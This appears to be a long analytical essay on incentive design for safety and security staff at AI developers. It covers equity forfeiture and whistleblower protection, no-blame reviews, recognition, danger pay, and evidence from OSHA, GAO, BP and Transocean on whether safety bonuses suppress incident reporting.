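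Nobody is known to have lost vested equity under these agreements, but a threat can silence people even if the employer never carries it out. Nobody can count the warnings that former staff would have given if they had felt free to speak. The episode also shows that an employer can gain this power through unclear clauses in several documents, so a promise about one document may not reassure staff.

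Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He publicly warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he no longer had anything to gain from a rise in Anthropic's valuation. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety, but he feared that competition would lead it to cut corners.

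Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving, and Mills's report does not suggest that the company took it to punish him for speaking. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he kept some financial interest in the industry. Most engineers with four years of grants ahead of them would find it harder to leave. Some may stay and keep quiet until their next shares vest, even if nobody threatens them.

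OpenAI had dropped its own six-month wait in December 2025. If Anthropic had done the same, Coxon could probably have left with a few months' worth of shares. Shorter gaps between vesting dates reduce the pay that staff lose by resigning over a safety concern. They don't weaken the deterrent against theft if the developer can still reclaim shares from people who steal.

### Narrow grounds and an independent decision

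A developer can keep most of the deterrent without the power to silence staff if it limits forfeiture to defined misconduct, has someone independent decide each case, and never takes equity because of a protected report. A report counts as protected here if an employee makes it in good faith to the board, a regulator, the police or an official internal channel, even if she is wrong.

The list of misconduct should be short enough for staff to remember. It could include copying weights or secret code to an unapproved place, selling confidential information, falsifying a safety test, and deleting logs to hide any of these. It should not include broad phrases such as "harm to the company's reputation", because a manager could apply them to almost any criticism. It should also leave out honest mistakes and false alarms.

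| What the employee did | Does she lose deferred pay? |
|---|---|
| Sent model weights to a competitor | Yes |
| Told a regulator that a manager had skipped a safety test, and was wrong in good faith | No |
| Stopped a training run because of a faulty log | No |
| Left a password exposed and reported it promptly | No |
| Gave her lawyer a test report as evidence of a suspected crime | No |
| Copied the weights to her own computer as evidence | Yes |

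The last two rows are the hardest, because a person gathering evidence for a report can look just like a thief in the access logs. A 2016 US law protects people who confidentially give trade secrets to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. But some dangerous decisions at AI developers are legal, and that law would not cover reports about them, so the developer's own rule has to. The rule can still exclude model weights, since a regulator can almost always examine a safety concern without getting a copy of the model from an employee.

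Whoever decides the case should not gain from the company's share price or report to its executives. An outside arbitrator would be suitable, and so might the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board, although they would need access to confidential evidence. The company would have to prove the misconduct, and the equity would stay in a separate account until the decision so that neither side could gain by delaying.

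These protections fail if the company can dismiss a critic for "poor performance" and let her unvested shares lapse. The arbitrator should also review dismissals that follow soon after a protected report. If the company cannot show that it would have dismissed her anyway, her shares should continue to vest. This would sometimes help an underperforming employee who made a report to protect her job, but that harms the developer much less than having staff who are afraid to speak up.

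Better detection would let the developer hold back less pay. With a 5% chance of catching a thief, the developer must hold back $6 million to offset the same $300,000 temptation. With a 50% chance, $600,000 is enough, and a critic has a tenth as much to lose. But logs good enough to catch half of all thieves will also show who opened the documents that later reached a regulator. Managers should therefore need the arbitrator's permission before they search those logs for the source of a report.

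## The case for protecting and recognising those who act

An arbitrator can stop a company from taking a critic's shares. But an engineer who refuses a request or stops a run can also lose a good review, a team bonus or her colleagues' goodwill, and rules on forfeiture don't cover those. Supporters of protection and recognition believe these losses explain much of the silence and hesitation in safety work. They think most security staff already want to do the right thing and don't need extra pay to read code carefully or question an odd alarm. They say the employer should protect staff from being penalised for this work and show that it values those who do it.

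Some AI staff have asked for much the same. In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter known as Right to Warn. TechRepublic's *Some Generative AI Company Employees Pen Letter Wanting ‘Right to Warn’* lists its demands, none of which was for money. They include an end to retaliation, an anonymous way to raise concerns and a culture of open criticism. All the signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

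Critics still face risks. Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had accused it of putting its corporate interests before safety. The company cited "breach of trust". These facts alone don't show whether it dismissed them for their criticism or for a real breach, and colleagues who are unsure may keep quiet.

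An employer has four tools for protecting and recognising staff:

| Tool | What the employer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Making people whole | Restores what someone lost by acting in good faith | Pays the engineer's bonus as if her stop had not delayed the launch |
| Pay for burden or danger | Pays for a demanding duty, whatever happens during it | Pays her for a night on call even if no alarm goes off |
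| Recognition | Shows her and her colleagues that it values the work | Counts a careful refusal towards promotion |
| No-blame treatment | Does not punish honest mistakes | Keeps a promptly reported error out of her review |

### Covering what people lose

Suppose the engineer stops a run because of what turns out to be a badly configured log, and the launch misses the deadline for a bonus of $30,000 to each of the ten people on her team. If the developer pays her the $30,000 anyway, she neither loses nor gains money by stopping the run. She therefore has no reason to stop runs for profit, as she might if the developer paid a cash reward for each stop.

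However, her nine colleagues have lost $270,000 between them, and they know whose decision it was. The developer should therefore protect the whole team. The simplest way is to announce in advance that time lost to a good-faith stop does not count towards any deadline.

A missed promotion is harder to make up for, because a manager who resents a refusal is unlikely to give that as the reason. Two years later, the developer could check whether people who stopped work or made reports had received lower ratings and smaller raises than similar colleagues. With only 20 such people, the developer would detect only large differences.

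Dismissal would cost an employee far more. If she had three years of unvested grants at OpenAI's 2025 average, she could lose about $4.5 million. Continued vesting can replace the money, but it can't restore her access to the work or get her hired by another developer. A rule that keeps her in her job is therefore worth more to her than compensation for losing it.

### Paying for the burden of being on call

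Google's site reliability engineers, who keep services such as Search and Gmail running, are a well-documented example of staff being paid for the burden of their work. They take turns being on call, ready to deal with an alarm at any hour, usually within 5 minutes for urgent services and 30 minutes for others. *Being On-Call* explains that Google compensates out-of-hours duty with time off or cash, up to a fixed share of salary.

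The rates come from less official sources. Great Circle's *how often should your engineers be on call* (2018) put them at 66% of normal hourly pay for the 5-minute duty and 33% for the 30-minute duty, with the total capped at 15% of base salary unless a vice president approved more. The blogger alienchow writes in *Debugging SRE #2* that the engineers earn this money whether or not an alarm goes off. Most other software engineers at Google get nothing extra for being on call, and Meta pays its platform engineers a higher salary instead. Google has since published a rewritten edition of *Site Reliability Engineering*, the book that describes these practices, so the terms may have changed.

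This kind of pay doesn't change what the engineer gains or loses by acting on an alarm. If Google paid her for each incident, she would have a reason to treat minor oddities as emergencies, and a bonus for quiet nights would give her a reason to ignore real emergencies.

The cap also protects her from exhaustion. A week of round-the-clock duty includes 128 hours outside a 40-hour working week. At the 66% rate, those hours earn about 2.1 weeks' salary, so she would reach the 15% cap after fewer than four such weeks a year. The company therefore needs about 14 people to cover a full year this way, or teams in different time zones that share the day.

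Google also tries to protect engineers' judgement by allowing at most two incidents in a 12-hour shift, because dealing with one properly takes about six hours. It warns that after an alert has gone off three times for a harmless reason, the engineer is tempted to assume the fourth has the same cause. A developer that wants people to take alarms seriously should therefore quickly repair any faulty log that sets off false ones, which may do more good than raising pay for the engineer on call.

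### Reviews without blame

After a serious failure, Google's engineers write a postmortem, a record of what happened, why, and what they will change. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes these reviews as blameless, meaning the writers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. They ask why that information was wrong or incomplete, or why the system let one mistake do so much damage.

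People who expect punishment hide problems, which is a practical reason to protect those who report them. Suppose that reporting an exposed password would cost an engineer $20,000 of her bonus, and that her employer discovers 5% of the exposed passwords that staff don't report. If she cares only about money, the penalty for concealment must exceed $400,000 to make reporting the better choice. If reporting costs her nothing, even a small penalty is enough. Airlines use similar reasoning when they protect pilots who report their own errors.

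Google credits this culture with reducing its outages, but it has not published a comparison with teams that assign blame. In a later workbook chapter, also called *Postmortem Culture*, it describes a fault in its automation that wiped the disks of a whole class of servers around the world. A similar incident three years later did much less damage, because engineers had made the repairs the first review recommended. That supports carrying out a review's recommendations, but it doesn't show how much difference leaving out blame made.

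### Where no-blame treatment stops

This protection needs a limit in security work, because the assumption that people meant well is sometimes false. A person who copied files to an unexpected location may have misread an instruction or may have been stealing them. The two Google chapters do not cover how to treat recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk.

Safety researchers in other industries have tried to draw that line. The psychologist James Reason popularised a substitution test, in which reviewers ask whether other people with similar training might well have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing one person will achieve little, and the employer should change the situation.

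Consider three engineers who each approved a change that exposed the model weights:

- One read the code for two hours and missed a subtle flaw. Most of her colleagues would probably have missed it too, so she deserves protection.
- Another glanced at it because 40 changes were waiting and everyone on the team approved them that way. The test protects her as well, which may seem too lenient. The developer should shorten the queue and announce that from then on it will treat unread approvals as misconduct.
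- A third switched off a warning that she understood, in order to meet a launch date. Few colleagues would have done that, and the employer can punish her.

A developer should respond to a careless approval in the same way whether or not a theft follows. If it forgives staff when nothing happens but dismisses them when a thief gets in, staff will learn to hide their mistakes until they know how much harm they did.

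The developer also needs to separate reviews from investigations. If reviewers find signs of deliberate harm, they should stop and hand the case to investigators. Staff should know in advance what triggers a handover, and that managers cannot use honest statements from an ordinary review in decisions about pay. Otherwise, once an engineer gets a bad rating for openly describing a mistake, staff will probably stop being open about theirs.

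### The engineer Google applauded

Google has published a story about an engineer who was recognised after a mistake. At a company meeting in 2014, the site reliability engineer described a release that had taken down a critical service for four minutes. He had reversed it at once and prevented a much longer outage. Colleagues gave him two peer bonuses, small cash awards that Google staff can arrange for each other, and an audience of thousands, including the company's founders, applauded him.

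Google's *Emergency Response* gives a fuller account of the incident, which makes it clearer what they were rewarding. On a Friday, the engineer sent out a configuration change that made machines behind nearly all of Google's public services crash and restart repeatedly. He happened to be watching internal messages and saw that many colleagues had lost access to company systems. He reversed the change within five minutes of sending it, before he knew that public services had failed too. He then told the engineers on call that his change was probably the cause. Some services took up to an hour to recover.

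He suspected his own work, acted before he had proof, and admitted his part to people who were still looking for the cause, all of which a developer should want to reward. Google acknowledged that luck also helped, since following those messages was not a normal part of releasing a change.

But he learned within minutes that he had been right. If a broken cable had caused the complaints, reversing the change would have been just as sensible, but it would have fixed nothing, and he would probably have had no story to tell at the meeting. Google's account includes no reward for a reversal that turned out to be unnecessary. An engineer who stops a training run may never find out what caused the alarm, and stopping it usually costs more than undoing a configuration change.

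An AI developer that copies Google should therefore hide the outcomes from the judges, as in a fair pay review. Once a quarter, a few experienced colleagues could read short accounts of every stop and refusal and choose the best-judged ones. Some of the winners would be people who had raised false alarms, and seeing them recognised would reassure other staff more than a promise in a handbook.

Applauding quick recoveries also overlooks people who prevent failures. A colleague who had insisted on fuller testing might have prevented the outage, and nobody would have known. Google had planned to improve that kind of testing the following quarter and moved the work up only after the outage.

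The company tries to correct for this by also rewarding repairs, warning that they may never get done if engineers earn credit only for writing postmortems. Twice a year it sets aside a week for repairs and gives small gifts to whoever completes the most tasks. These gifts are a bonus for a measured result, so engineers may choose the easiest repairs first, though such small gifts give them little reason to.

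### What experiments on recognition found

Field experiments suggest that recognition can change behaviour even when it brings no money. Kosfeld and Neckermann (2011), in *Getting More Work for Nothing*, hired students to work on a database for an international charity and told some of them in advance that the best performer would receive a congratulatory card. Output in that group was about 12% higher on average.

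In *Employee recognition and performance*, Bradler, Dur and colleagues (2016) studied surprise recognition. They hired 363 people, mainly students, to enter data individually in rooms of eight for three hours at a flat wage of €25. After two hours, the researchers publicly gave signed thank-you cards to everyone in some rooms, to the best three performers in others, and to only the best performer in a third set. The remaining rooms received no cards. The table shows how much the cards raised performance in the last hour, as summarised by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research organisation.

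| Who received a card | Whole room | People with a card | People without a card |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 5.2% | 5.2% | – |
| Best three | 7.3% | 3.3% | More than 10% |
| Best one | 5.6% | Close to zero | 6.6% |

When only some people received cards, the others improved most. Bradler and colleagues thought that people wanted to keep up with those around them, and that those without cards realised they were behind. This suggests that when an AI developer gives an award for a careful refusal, the main benefit may be that other staff learn what normal conduct is. If so, thanking the person privately would lose most of that benefit.

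In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (2016), Jana Gallus reported an experiment that gave purely symbolic awards to randomly chosen Wikipedia volunteers. The awards made newcomers noticeably more likely to keep contributing. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the paper, the volunteers wrote under pseudonyms, so an award could hardly help their careers.

The tasks in these experiments were very different from security work. The two experiments that measured output used simple jobs in which researchers could count what each person produced, and Bradler and colleagues followed people for only one hour after handing out the cards. Managers of a security team have no such count, so they may give awards to whoever is most visible. The experiments also didn't require anyone to annoy a powerful colleague to earn a card. The Wikipedia result is more relevant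 to keeping people in a job that brings little outside credit, but it concerned whether people stayed, not how carefully they worked.

Recognition may also add less for people who already believe in the work. Kosfeld, Neckermann and Yang (2017) varied how meaningful a job seemed and found that recognition had less effect when the job seemed more meaningful, while the effect of money stayed the same. Many security engineers at AI developers probably think their work matters a great deal, so a company should not expect recognition to replace good pay.

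Public recognition can still protect such people. If the chief executive has thanked an engineer for delaying a launch, the head of that launch will find it harder to describe her as uncooperative in her next review.

### Recognising work that must stay secret

A developer can't publicly thank someone for secret work, such as the engineer's repair to the monitoring of the weights. Intelligence services have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI developers have, and some of their staff are now moving to AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported that OpenAI was among the companies recruiting them.

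The CIA gives medals at closed ceremonies, and undercover officers often cannot take them home or mention them to outsiders. Its internal journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, publishes classified articles alongside public ones, so an analyst can build a reputation among colleagues cleared to read the classified work. Such recognition can help with promotion, but it does little for someone who wants to leave.

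Clifford Cocks's career shows how much outside credit a person can lose by working in secret. In 1973, as a young mathematician at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, he devised an encryption method that three academics independently invented in 1977. It became known as RSA, after their initials, and they later won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. GCHQ revealed Cocks's work only in December 1997, less than a month after the death of James Ellis, the colleague whose idea he had built on. Cocks did become GCHQ's chief mathematician, so the people who could see his work evidently valued it.

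An AI developer could combine three measures. The first is a small review panel cleared to see such work. One member who already knows the system would check the technical details, while two senior people from elsewhere in the company would read a summary of the danger, the engineer's options and her reasons. This limits how many people learn about the flaw, though the two senior people have to trust the summary.

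The second is promotion credit. The panel could tell the promotion committee that the work met the standard for the next grade, without describing the work. Secrecy makes favouritism easier to hide, so someone outside the security team should recheck a sample of these decisions each year.

Finally, the developer could promise to review whether the engineer may describe what she did, either when it replaces the system that contained the flaw or after three years. If she leaves before then, the developer could confirm her grade and the panel's rating to a new employer she names. She should not post that confirmation online, because a spy could use it to find people who know how the weights are protected.

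The evidence for these measures is indirect. Gallus's results suggest that people can value recognition within a closed community even if it brings them nothing outside it. But Wikipedia's volunteers could have stopped contributing and lost little, while an engineer who gives up publishing may damage her career for years in a way that a secret medal won't repair.

### Threats, protection and danger pay

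In 2026 some people at AI developers also faced physical threats. The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, which drew on police records from San Francisco, reports that in April a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that somebody was going to kill a senior executive. Five days earlier, someone had tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home. Prosecutors charged a man from Texas, who pleaded not guilty.

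Some threats targeted ordinary staff. A man who had applied to Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened employees' children, although he said he did not really want to hurt anyone. In June an angry customer wrote that he would come to the office with a pistol to demand a refund. Liferaft, a company that monitors online threats, counted seven times as many threats against AI chiefs and data centres in May as in late February. The number fell somewhat in June.

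The cost of protecting executives is public. In 2025, Anthropic spent $2.75 million protecting Dario Amodei and $1.29 million protecting Daniela Amodei (Lin, 2026, *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*). Meta spent about $22.5 million on Mark Zuckerberg's security, including a $14 million allowance for him and his family.

No comparable figure is public for other staff at AI developers. World Journal's *頂尖AI公司防間諜 要求員工別做「這些事」*, a Chinese-language report, described $2.7 million as Anthropic's spending on security for employees, including Amodei, but Lin's breakdown shows that all of it was for Amodei. Developers may still be protecting other staff, since spending on engineers' protection, like their bonuses, would not normally appear in a filing.

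Some of the security measures for ordinary staff are known. Anthropic has had guards around the clock since 2024, keeps track of people who have behaved worryingly and tells employees about new threats. World Journal reported that OpenAI asks staff not to wear clothes with its logo outside the office and that Anthropic reminds staff to hide their badges. In 2026 Anthropic asked its San Francisco staff to work from home for two days because its guard contractor had warned of a possible strike, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home*. The guards' union said it had not called a strike vote.

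No AI developer is known to pay its staff extra for danger, but some government employers do. The US State Department adds up to 35% to the basic pay of civilian staff in dangerous places. The allowance depends on the posting, so staff receive it whether or not they are attacked or do anything brave.

The same approach fits AI developers less well. Danger there depends more on working for a well-known company than on doing safety work, and a guard or receptionist may face more of it than an engineer who protects the model weights. The risk of death is also probably very small. American transport officials value preventing one expected death at roughly $13 million, so if the job added a yearly risk of one in 100,000, that would justify danger pay of only about $130 a year. Staff might find that insulting, but across 5,000 employees it adds up to $650,000 a year, which could pay for home security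 for people who have received threats and for removing staff addresses from commercial databases.

A few employees risk being threatened by a criminal or spy who wants the model weights. More pay would not make them safer. Two-person approval gives them some protection, as long as potential attackers know that no employee can copy the weights alone.

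## Do safety bonuses reduce harm or only reports of harm?

Supporters of tying pay to measured results expect a safety bonus to prevent accidents, while critics expect it mainly to reduce the number that staff record. Either effect would lower the number of recorded accidents, so an employer that checks only its own incident log can't tell them apart. No AI developer is known to have published results that would settle the question, and Microsoft made too many other changes alongside its security bonus for anyone to isolate the bonus's effect. The evidence below comes from factories, building sites, refineries and drilling rigs.

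### How one report can cost a team $200,000

Suppose an AI developer promises each of 20 security engineers $10,000 if the team logs no incidents during the year. In October, one of them discovers that she left a password where outsiders could have read it. She changes it within a minute, and nothing suggests that anyone used it. If she reports the mistake, the team loses $200,000, including her own $10,000.

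The same bonus gives her much less reason to be careful than to hide a mistake. If checking her work more thoroughly all year would lower the chance of an incident by one percentage point, the extra care would raise her expected bonus by $100. Keeping quiet in October would raise it by almost $10,000 if nobody is likely to discover the mistake. An engineer who would never conceal a mistake still has the $100 incentive to be careful, so the bonus can make some members of a team more careful and others less honest.

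The employer could instead deduct $500 from each person for every logged incident. A report would then cost the team $10,000, but preventing an incident would also be worth only a twentieth as much.

Some incidents are much easier to hide than others. Nobody can hide an explosion, but a leaked password leaves little trace if someone changes it quickly. If researchers find that reports of minor incidents fell sharply after an employer introduced a bonus and reports of serious ones did not, staff have probably stopped reporting some of the minor ones.

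### GAO's search for evidence

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked for evidence on whether safety bonuses reduce harm or only reports of harm. Its report, *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), distinguishes two types of incentive programme. Rate-based programmes reward low numbers of reported injuries and illnesses, for example by paying each worker $100 after a year without any. Behaviour-based programmes reward actions such as pointing out a hazard or suggesting an improvement.

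From a representative survey, GAO estimated that 22% of American manufacturing sites with at least 11 workers had a rate-based programme in 2010 and 14% had a behaviour-based one, with some running both. Nearly three-quarters of the sites with rate-based programmes rewarded workers for having no reported injuries. Pressure from customers seemed to make rate-based programmes more common. Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38% of those whose customers had asked for their injury rates had such a programme, compared with 13% of the others. An AI developer whose customers ask about past security incidents may feel similar pressure to keep the number low.

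The research on whether these programmes work was weak. GAO went through more than 600 abstracts and found only six sound studies of safety incentives, each limited to one profession, industry or region. Their results were mixed:

- Two studies examined whether incentives affected reporting, and both found no effect. One asked nurses in two states how often colleagues reported injuries, and the other studied a behaviour-based programme. Both relied on workers' perceptions, which may be wrong.
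- One study found fewer injuries under behaviour-based programmes and no effect from rate-based ones.
- Two studies found fewer injuries but did not separate the two types of programme. In one of them, the improvement was short-lived.
- One study of safe working practices was inconclusive.

Three of the six studies support the idea that incentives reduce injuries, but none of those three measured how many injuries workers had hidden. Several of the more than 50 experts and industry officials GAO interviewed thought rate-based programmes could discourage reporting, especially where injuries were easy to hide, rewards were large, or a whole team lost its reward because of one person. Their concern is informed and plausible, but the two studies in GAO's review that looked for such an effect did not find one.

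GAO found better evidence that it matters how managers treat safety. Of 21 studies of safety culture, 16 linked a good culture to safer behaviour, fewer injuries or more reporting. GAO concluded that a bonus might discourage reports at sites where workers fear their managers but not at others.

### Studies that checked the count

Researchers can rarely see workers' medical records, so they cannot identify those who did not report an injury. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) were able to compare the official injury logs of 38 construction contractors with medical claims from the contractors' shared insurance scheme. The logs omitted 81% of the injuries they should have included at companies with a poor safety climate, and 47% at companies with a good one. The study did not test bonuses, but it shows how unreliable injury counts can be, even at companies with a good safety climate.

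Lipscomb and colleagues (2013) surveyed 1,020 apprentice carpenters in the United States. Fewer than half said that workers at their site reported injuries all or most of the time. Reporting was 50% less common where employers disciplined workers over injuries, but the researchers found little connection between reporting and safety prizes or bonuses. This is some of the best evidence against the critics, although it comes from a single survey of what workers said about their sites. The rewards GAO found in manufacturing included many meals and gift cards, and workers who would not hide an injury for rewards that small might hide one for $10,000.

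Some employers test workers for drugs after any reported injury, which gives a worker who has taken drugs a reason not to report an injury. According to GAO, Morantz and Mas found evidence at a large retail chain that such tests discourage reports of minor injuries that are easy to hide. Critics would expect a large rate-based bonus to have the same effect.

A controlled trial supports measured pay, although it tested a different type of measure. Sparer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned a reward programme to four of eight American building sites, where workers earned rewards if inspectors scored the physical conditions highly enough. After about five months, workers at those four sites rated safety there about 1.6 points higher on a 50-point scale, relative to the other sites. The design had a clear advantage because workers could not raise an inspection score by hiding an injury. But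 the gain was small, and the trial measured workers' opinions about safety, not injuries.

### What American regulators have allowed

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety law, has changed its position on these bonuses several times. Its Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) exempt employers with exemplary safety systems from routine inspections. In *Further Improvements to VPP* (2009), OSHA promised to check that participants' incentive programmes did not discourage reporting. A year later its head, David Michaels, criticised employers that offered pizza parties or raffles for a truck, according to the trade magazine ISHN. He preferred rewards for reporting close calls, removing hazards and using the authority to stop work.

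In June 2011 OSHA banned rate-based programmes at VPP sites. Officials in one region told GAO that almost 20% of VPP participants there were breaking the new rule. After GAO recommended more consistent treatment, OSHA extended the ban to its programme for small employers in 2013 and added safety incentives to its inspectors' manual in 2015, as GAO later recorded.

In May 2016, OSHA issued a wider rule that prohibited employers from retaliating against workers who report injuries. The agency initially warned that withholding a bonus because of a reported injury could break this rule, but it took a more favourable view of bonuses under a new administration. Stille (2018), in *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs*, told OSHA's regional offices that employers may always reward reports of hazards and near misses. Employers may also pay bonuses for low injury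 rates if they take adequate precautions to keep workers free to report injuries.

In the 2018 memo, Stille still accepts much of the critics' argument. A promise not to retaliate may not be enough on its own, Stille writes, particularly when a worker who reports an injury would lose a substantial reward. The suggested precautions include paying workers to identify unsafe conditions, training them in their reporting rights, and accurately measuring how willing they are to report. The memo cites no new research on whether bonuses suppress reports, so the change in policy is not evidence that bonuses are harmless.

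The latest VPP rules, set out in OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026), took effect on 16 June 2026. They require participants to track both leading and lagging indicators and to show continual improvement in at least four of eight leading ones. These include the time managers take to respond to reports, the number of workers who have completed safety training, and the number of hazards, near misses and first-aid cases that workers report. Employers have to interpret the number of reports carefully, since it can rise because a site has become more dangerous or because its workers have become more willing to report.

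OSHA has also relied on reported injuries. When GAO studied VPP, a site had to keep its average injury rate below its industry's average to stay in the programme, which exempted it from routine inspections. An employer could therefore avoid those inspections partly by recording fewer injuries, even if it paid no bonuses.

### BP before Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007). Workers restarting a production unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped from a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that caught fire. GAO noted that the refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness.

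According to Understanding Society's *The US Chemical Safety Board* (2019), the board concluded that BP's management had measured and rewarded personal safety rather than process safety. Personal safety concerns common accidents such as slips, falls and car crashes, while process safety means keeping dangerous substances contained and under control. BP managers' performance contracts gave the most weight to financial results and cost cuts. Their safety measures covered deaths, injuries, days off work and vehicle accidents, but not process safety.

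BP asked a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its American refineries. The panel found that BP had greatly improved its injury rates and mistaken this for a sign that process safety was acceptable, according to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*. GAO reported that the panel also found that workers feared reprisals for reporting potentially risky conditions.

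BP had warnings that an injury rate could not capture. Between 1994 and 2004, the same vent system was involved in eight serious incidents, most of which released clouds of flammable vapour near the ground. A release that hurts nobody doesn't raise the injury rate, even if it nearly kills people. Accidents at the site also killed three workers in 2004, another sign of danger. That year, BP's executives challenged their refineries to cut a further 25% from the next year's budgets, according to Carolyn Merritt, chair of the Chemical Safety Board, in EHS Today's *CSB*.

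OSHA, the regulator, also relied mainly on injury rates to choose which sites to inspect. It carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, despite the fatal accidents there (see Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*).

The Texas City explosion is better evidence that BP measured the wrong danger than that workers hid injuries. The drop in injury rates may well have been real, so the bonuses may have achieved what BP paid for. Old equipment and tight budgets also contributed to the explosion, so nobody can tell whether it would have happened without the bonuses. The multitask model suggests that bonuses for preventing falls could draw attention away from dangerous equipment, but a single disaster is not enough to test the model.

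The Baker panel also wanted BP to keep paying for safety, and recommended that a significant part of refinery managers' and supervisors' pay depend on process safety goals. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to reward teams for removing unnecessary access to model weights, even if its current bonus for losing fewer laptops appears to be working.

### Transocean's bonuses for 2010

The drilling company Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, a rig working for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, managers from both companies visited the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that caused lost working time. That evening, oil and gas burst from the well and exploded. Eleven of the 126 people on board died, nine of them Transocean employees, and the well leaked for 87 days.

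A year later, Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been the best year for safety in its history, as measured by its standards. Safety determined 25% of the executives' cash bonuses, and they received about two-thirds of the target amount for that part. The calculation used the rate of recorded injuries and a score for how serious each incident could have been, which was at least meant to account for danger as well as actual harm.

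The standard formula for an injury rate explains how a company can have such a year:

injury rate = recorded cases × 200,000 / hours worked

The 200,000 hours equal a year of full-time work by 100 people. In a company with 20,000 full-time workers, each recorded case adds 0.005 to the rate, whether it is a death or a cut that needs stitches. Eleven deaths add 0.055, which the company can offset by having 11 fewer sprains and cuts than the year before, or by failing to record 11 of them.

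A board can also override a formula, as Transocean's did for 2009, when it paid executives no bonuses because four workers had died that year. For 2010 it followed the formula, despite a much worse disaster. After public criticism, the executives gave their safety bonuses, worth more than $250,000, to a fund for the victims' families.

As at Texas City, there had been an earlier warning in which nobody was hurt. In December 2009, the crew of another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, wrongly concluded from a test that their well was secure. Gas then entered the well, but the crew closed it in time. Transocean drew lessons from the incident but did not get them to the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, who also misread a test. Paying a bonus for passing on such lessons, and checking by asking other crews what they had learned, might have been more useful than paying one for avoiding minor injuries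 such as sprains.

The bonus formula probably did not cause the blowout. The executives were not on the rig that evening, and both companies had much larger sums at stake in finishing a well that was behind schedule. The formula matters more as an example of how a safety score can mislead a board. Its members could see an excellent score for a year in which their company had one of the worst accidents in its industry.

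After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, BP made safety the only measure for bonuses in its operating businesses for the last quarter of 2010. This showed staff what the new chief executive cared about, but a single quarter after a catastrophe is little evidence of how such a bonus would work in normal times.

### Safety terms in executive pay

Executives decide how much a company spends on maintenance, training and staffing, so a safety bonus might do more good in their contracts than in an engineer's. They have less opportunity to hide an individual injury, although they can pressure the managers who record injuries. Few studies have looked directly at how safety terms in executives' contracts relate to injuries, so most of the evidence concerns broader goals.

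Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) followed companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, from 2004 to 2013. The share that tied some executive pay to social or environmental goals, including employee safety, rose from 12% to 37%. After adopting such goals, companies became more valuable, earned better ratings for social responsibility and produced fewer emissions. Supporters of tying pay to measured results can reasonably cite this as a sign that executives respond to these goals.

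The study compared the same companies before and after the change, so its results can't be explained by responsible companies having always been better. A change of priorities could still explain them, because a board that has just decided to take safety seriously may add it to the chief executive's contract and replace old equipment in the same year. Emissions and ratings are also poor substitutes for injuries, and even a drop in recorded injuries might only mean that workers reported fewer of them.

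An earlier study of 469 American companies in polluting industries was less encouraging (Berrone and Gomez-Mejia, 2009). Companies with an explicit policy of paying executives for environmental performance did not reward it more than the others did, so the policies seemed largely symbolic. An AI developer's safety bonus could be similarly symbolic if its board gave every executive roughly the target score each year.

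Caskey and Ozel (2017) provided indirect support for safety bonuses. They found higher injury rates at American companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The companies with higher injury rates also had heavier workloads and unusually low spending of some kinds. If pressure to meet financial targets leads managers to neglect safety, a safety target of similar weight might counter that pressure, but Caskey and Ozel did not test this.

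A better study would use an outcome that companies cannot easily hide, such as deaths, but deaths are too rare for most studies of executive pay. A company with 20,000 workers and a typical American death rate of 3.5 per 100,000 workers a year would have seven deaths in ten years. To detect a 20% reduction reliably, researchers would need about 500 years of data from companies of that size with the bonus and another 500 from companies without it. They could get this by following fifty companies in each group for ten years.

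### How an AI developer could find out

An AI developer could get an answer sooner by counting common security mistakes in two independent ways. Staff would keep logging exposed passwords, secret files in unapproved places and access that someone should have removed. Auditors who don't see the staff log would search a sample of systems for the same mistakes. Both counts would run for several months before the developer introduced a bonus and continue afterwards.

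From 2009, OSHA inspectors compared employers' injury logs with workers' medical records and interviewed workers and managers. By October 2011 they had inspected 264 sites and found errors that affected the injury rate at almost half of them, although the most common errors were minor. According to GAO, OSHA had not chosen a representative sample, and its inspectors did not consider bonuses consistently. The results therefore could not show whether bonuses had affected the logs.

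If staff and auditors find mistakes independently, the developer can estimate the true number:

estimated total = (logged by staff × found by auditors) / found by both

The table gives an invented example in which the bonus reduces logged mistakes from 60 to 36.

| | Logged by staff | Found by auditors | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bonus | 60 | 50 | 30 | 100 |
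| After, if staff make fewer mistakes | 36 | 30 | 18 | 60 |
| After, if staff only report fewer | 36 | 50 | 18 | 100 |

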